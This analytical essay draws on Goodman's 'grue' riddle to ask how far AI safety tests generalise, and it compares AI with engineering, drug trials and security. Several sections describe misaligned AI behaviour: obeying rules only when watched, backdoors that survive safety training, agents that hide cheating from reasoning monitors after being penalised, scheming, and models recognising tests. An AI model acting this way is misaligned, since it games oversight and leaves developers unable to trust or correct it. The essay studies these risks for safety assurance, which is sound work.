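In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which observed patterns people may project onto new cases. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before that date. If every emerald examined before that date is green, then every one of them is also grue. The same evidence therefore fits both the prediction that the next emerald examined after the date will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

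Nobody believes the second prediction, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts one failed answer, that "grue" is suspect because its definition mentions a date. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green", as grue before the date and bleen afterwards. Goodman's own answer was that we make predictions using the words that have worked in past predictions. Scorzato (2025) stresses in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that Goodman was asking which conjectures are legitimate and accepted that nothing guarantees they will come true.

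Rival descriptions of this kind are common in AI testing. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a model that scores well on legal questions. It may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the relevant text, or only at recognising patterns from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the test results, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model would write a memo that requires finding current law. More questions of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

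Drug companies have faced the same choice. TeGenero expected people to tolerate TGN1412 as its monkeys had, because the receptors in the two species matched. A better description would also have included which immune cells carry the receptor.

Reynolds lists four kinds of evidence that can justify a projection. Evaluators can sample the cases they want to predict, as pilots do when they stall an airliner in flight. They can vary whatever might change the result, as the F-1's engineers did with pressure and mixture. They can use background knowledge, such as the conservation of mass in a pipe. They can also repeat the work in a new setting, such as another laboratory. In the engineering and medical cases that went well, people had at least one of these kinds of evidence. These cases therefore don't refute the first premise of the weak version, and the remaining dispute is over the second,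 that networks have no useful regularity.

Even well-supported projections may not together support the conclusion drawn from them. Some companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented answers because the tools looked up real documents. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found invented material in the answers to more than 17% of queries. The companies knew that the tools retrieved documents, but had not shown that the answers would be faithful to them.

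### A rule obeyed only when someone is watching

For AI, Goodman's problem is most serious when the rival description is "obeys the rule whenever someone would notice a violation". *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that negotiates by email and must not disclose private messages. Training penalises only disclosures that somebody notices, so it penalises neither an agent that always keeps the rule nor one that keeps it only when a breach would be noticed.

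Training may even favour the second agent. Suppose one task in 50 can be completed only by making a disclosure, and nobody notices when an agent does so. The agent that discloses on those tasks completes an extra 2% of its tasks and earns more reward, and its record is just as clean.

Baum and colleagues claim that no test of behaviour can rule out that a trained model behaves this way, because a model that behaves well when it seems to be unobserved may have recognised the test. They do not claim that every trained model does so. Developers can catch some violations by reviewing records of real use, much as researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on the road, but they will miss any that leave no trace in those records.

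*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites 2024 experiments in which researchers gave models a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The backdoors could survive further safety training, most persistently in the largest models, and training against attacks sometimes taught a model to hide the behaviour better. The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so these results do not show how often ordinary training produces them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* recommends disturbing a model's internal representations and measuring whether its behaviour returns to normal, a test similar to the one used to rate a rocket engine's stability.

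Some safety cases state the projection they depend on. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) is a template for arguing that a model will not secretly work against its developer. One of its assumptions is that if a feature of training looks harmless in experiments where scheming is easy to detect, it will also be harmless in the real training run. A reviewer can at least see that assumption and ask for evidence for it.

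### Conservation laws and scaling laws

Critics of the comparison with engineering can object that pipes, engines and patients follow regularities, and that networks might have none comparable. Conservation of momentum determines most of the pipe formula. The F-1's engineers could use acoustics to estimate what frequencies to expect. People share most of their physiology, so a drug that helps several thousand patients will probably help similar patients.

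Networks have regularities, some of them precise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects many of them. The best known are scaling laws, in which a network's average error falls as a power of its size, the amount of data or the computing power. OpenAI used one to forecast GPT-4's error. As with the pipe formula, researchers fit the exponents to measurements and cannot yet derive them for realistic networks.

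Researchers understand another regularity better. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. In a simple form of training that uses all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature of the error surface tends to rise to about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stay near that value. For a learning rate of 0.01, that value is 200.

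A one-dimensional example explains that limit. If the error is a parabola with curvature *c* and the learning rate is *r*, each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − *rc*. With a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature of 150 gives a multiplier of −0.5, so each step overshoots the lowest point but ends up closer to it, while a curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so each step ends up further away. In a real network, these growing swings push the weights back towards parts of the error surface where the curvature is lower.

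These regularities describe averages over many examples or weights, and Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. Safety often depends on rare behaviour that barely affects an average. If a model's error doubled on one passage in a million, its average error would rise by about 0.0001%, too little to notice. A scaling law can therefore be as reliable as a law of pipe friction and still be useless for predicting whether a model will help someone who wants to poison people.

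The objection is therefore too broad. Networks follow laws, but researchers have found few that concern the harms people fear. They could look for more by measuring how often models break particular rules in ordinary work, and whether that rate changes predictably from one model to the next. This would be most useful for failures that are common enough to measure.

### The 2017 dispute over alchemy

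AI researchers argued about missing theory well before anyone proposed safety cases for frontier models. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy", a collection of tricks that worked but few people understood.

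Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought that demanding theory first was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training would converge, even though the networks worked.

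The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied that the problem was a shortage of theory and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up to the talk, defines rigour mainly as "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". One of its examples is that adding numbers in a different order could lead training to a very different result. It calls for controlled experiments to explain such surprises, whereas many researchers were content to try things until a benchmark score improved. An engineer who fits a friction formula and tests where it holds would meet that standard, so Rahimi and Recht's complaint resembles the weak version.

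Rahimi also thought that the need for understanding depended on the use. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi as writing, "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine." Rahimi then contrasted those services with systems that govern health care and public debate.

The steam engine, one of LeCun's examples, also supports Rahimi. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes how high-pressure engines spread in the early nineteenth century and their boilers often exploded. The safety devices engineers added did not work well because nobody fully understood how pressure built up or how corrosion weakened the metal. Accident rates fell quickly only after the middle of the century, once engineers understood boilers better. LeCun was right that people can build a useful machine before they have a theory of it, but that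 does not show they can make it safe without one.

### Models justified by the models beneath them

Engineers often rely on layers of models, each justified by the one below. A designer of digital circuits treats every signal as a 0 or a 1. This simplification is reliable because a model of the transistors shows that the voltages for 0 and 1 stay well apart, and the physics of silicon supports that model. Software engineers can add more layers, up to a proof that a program never does a particular thing.

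A network runs on the same chips, so these layers guarantee that it multiplies its weights correctly. But they do not link those multiplications to claims about behavior, such as "the model will not reveal a password". Critics conclude that AI tests have no theory to support them, unlike engine tests, which are supported by a century of physics.

But there are also gaps between the layers in engineering and medicine. Engineers need measurements to predict the friction of a rusty pipe from the Navier–Stokes equations, and doctors need trials to predict a patient's mood from the chemistry of lithium. Knowing the lower layer often helps them foresee where the upper one will fail. For example, someone who knows that air forms shock waves at high speed has a reason to doubt that friction measurements made in slow water will hold for fast-moving air.

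Simon and colleagues hope to develop a missing layer of theory for neural networks, which they call "learning mechanics". It would be to interpretability roughly what physics is to biology. They acknowledge that theory still plays little part in everyday practice.

Layered models can also fail when an attacker exploits a lower layer. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading the rows next to them, an attack called Rowhammer. In the digital model, reading one row cannot change another, but in the physical memory, electrical disturbance between closely packed cells can. An attacker can deliberately produce a pattern of reads that ordinary programs would rarely produce.

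### Harm that nobody can undo

An exploding engine destroys one rocket, and a regulator can withdraw a drug while most of its users are still well. But some people fear that an advanced AI system could cause a disaster from which humanity would not recover. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between harms that society can recover from with tolerable losses and harms it cannot reverse, such as the loss of secret information. For example, a developer cannot make leaked model weights secret again.

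An approval must also support a lower failure rate when the possible harm is larger. Suppose that a fault has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 people, an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A fault that could kill a billion people would have the same average if its yearly probability were one in 100 billion. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through testing alone would require 300 billion years of testing without a failure.

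This objection weakens the comparison with drugs more than the comparison with reactors. Leveson argues that as accidents cause greater losses, engineers must put more effort into preventing the first one and cannot rely on learning from it. Nuclear engineers already work this way. They define design basis events, which are the worst earthquakes, floods and impacts that a plant must withstand, and add separate layers of protection in case one layer fails. A plant can still face an event worse than anyone planned for, and AI developers may find it hard to list the worst events at all.

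The strong version of the argument is somewhat more convincing for a disaster that can happen only once. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They could not estimate the risk from repeated trials, so they relied on calculations from known physics, and much of the remaining risk was that they had made a mistake.

Even here, the physicists needed only to show that the air would lose energy faster than any reaction could release it, not to predict the whole explosion. Someone assessing an AI system might similarly show that it lacks something a disaster would require, such as access to a network. That argument would cover one system in one setting, and someone would have to check it again whenever either changed.

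### Systems that adapt to their safeguards

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to taking safety engineering as the main model for AI. An airliner is dangerous mostly because it is complicated, and engineers make it safe by managing a huge number of parts that they understand. An AI system may have a fairly simple structure, but its main component is a network that nobody understands. The worst risks also come from opponents, who may be people misusing the AI or, if training goes badly, the AI itself. Unlike an engine, an opponent can search for conditions that the testers missed.

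Critics replied that alignment research aims to produce models that do not act as opponents. Shlegeris accepted that a safety case for such a model was possible in theory. However, there would still be people who want to misuse the model, and the problem of test awareness would remain.

Medicine has some experience with targets that adapt. Suppose one bacterium in 10 million can survive an antibiotic. A laboratory test on a million bacteria has a 90% chance of including no resistant ones. An infection of a billion bacteria contains about 100 resistant ones, which multiply after the drug has killed the rest. The test result was correct, but using the drug changed the population it described.

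Doctors have partial remedies for resistance. If one bacterium in 10 million resists each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in 100 trillion resists both. An infection of a billion bacteria then has about a one in 100,000 chance of containing even one. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. They also monitor resistance and keep some antibiotics in reserve.

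Training can select for behaviour much as antibiotics select for resistance. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised an AI agent when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed it. Like a weak antibiotic that leaves resistant bacteria alive, the penalty removed only the cheating that the monitor could detect. The parallel is limited because bacteria do not plan attacks or recognise a clinical trial. Combining antibiotics also works because the small chances of resistance to each drug multiply, whereas several AI safeguards may share a weakness, in which case their chances of failure would not multiply in this way.

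Security engineers do assure systems against opponents. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how they may specify a design basis threat, which is the most capable attacker that a site has to withstand. Cryptographers have gone further. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy, but cryptographers can now prove that breaking some codes would require solving a mathematical problem they believe to be hard. Such a proof covers attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they fit its assumptions. Nobody has a comparable proof about the requests that might get past a language model's safeguards.

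Baum and colleagues recommend making the worst violations impossible instead of training the model not to choose them. For example, an email agent can't disclose the contents of a confidential file if it has no access to the file. The safety claim then depends mainly on access controls, which people wrote and can inspect. This works only for violations that someone can specify in advance, and only when the agent doesn't need the file for its job. For other rules, developers can make violations rarer by rewarding an agent for reporting honestly that a task is impossible.

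### What the person deciding has to understand

Somebody has to understand the argument for releasing a network, even if nobody needs to understand the whole network. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands this argument. Companies work under time pressure, and AI can write documents that seem coherent but that no person has thought through.

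Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a statement of what they understand and how they could demonstrate it. For example, they should be able to explain the argument without help from an AI, predict how it would change if some evidence proved weaker, and suggest ways it could be wrong. They should also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Barrett and colleagues call a gap that does not affect the decision "felicitous ignorance".

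This distinction fits the drug cases well. The FDA does not know how lithium works, but its approval of the drug depends on trials in the kind of patients the label describes. TeGenero did not know enough about monkey immune cells, and this mattered because its choice of the first human dose depended on that knowledge.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robot maker that wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write code. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming inside Google. The robot maker could not rely on it because, in Reynolds' terms, Google's conclusion was not the premise the robot maker needed. The argument assumed Google's own oversight, which customers do not receive with the model. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while the robot maker wanted to keep losses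 below $10 million.

The team responded by adding controls and changing the company's decision from whether to deploy the model to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. The trial lasted 12 weeks, and the team did not test whether real decision-makers could demonstrate the understanding it asked for. The trial therefore shows that the method can expose a gap, but not that it leads to safer decisions.

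Barrett and colleagues discuss three kinds of safety argument: that a model cannot cause a harm, that controls would prevent the harm, or that the model is aligned and would not try to cause it. They expect the first kind to stop working for the most capable models, and they know of no safety case of the third kind that a customer could use. The table groups these and other kinds of claims by the version of the argument from missing regularities that applies to them.

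| Claim about a frontier AI model | Version that applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its average error in predicting text will be close to the forecast | Neither | A scaling law supports the forecast, at least near the range already measured |
| It gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of ordinary requests | Neither, while the model and its uses stay the same | Random samples of real requests can support the limit if the answers are marked accurately |
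| It is unable to carry out a dangerous task | Weak | Better tools, prompts or training may reveal an ability that the tests missed |
| Controls will stop it from taking a specified action | Weak, in part | People can inspect the controls, but an attacker may find a way round them |
| No request will get past its safeguards | Weak | No accepted theory covers the requests that nobody has tried |
| It obeys a rule even when nobody would notice a violation | Weak, and perhaps strong | Tests of behaviour cannot settle the claim, so evidence may have to come from the model's internal workings |
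| It will never cause an irreversible disaster | Both, unless it lacks something the disaster requires | There are no past failures to count, and the tolerable probability is too low to test |
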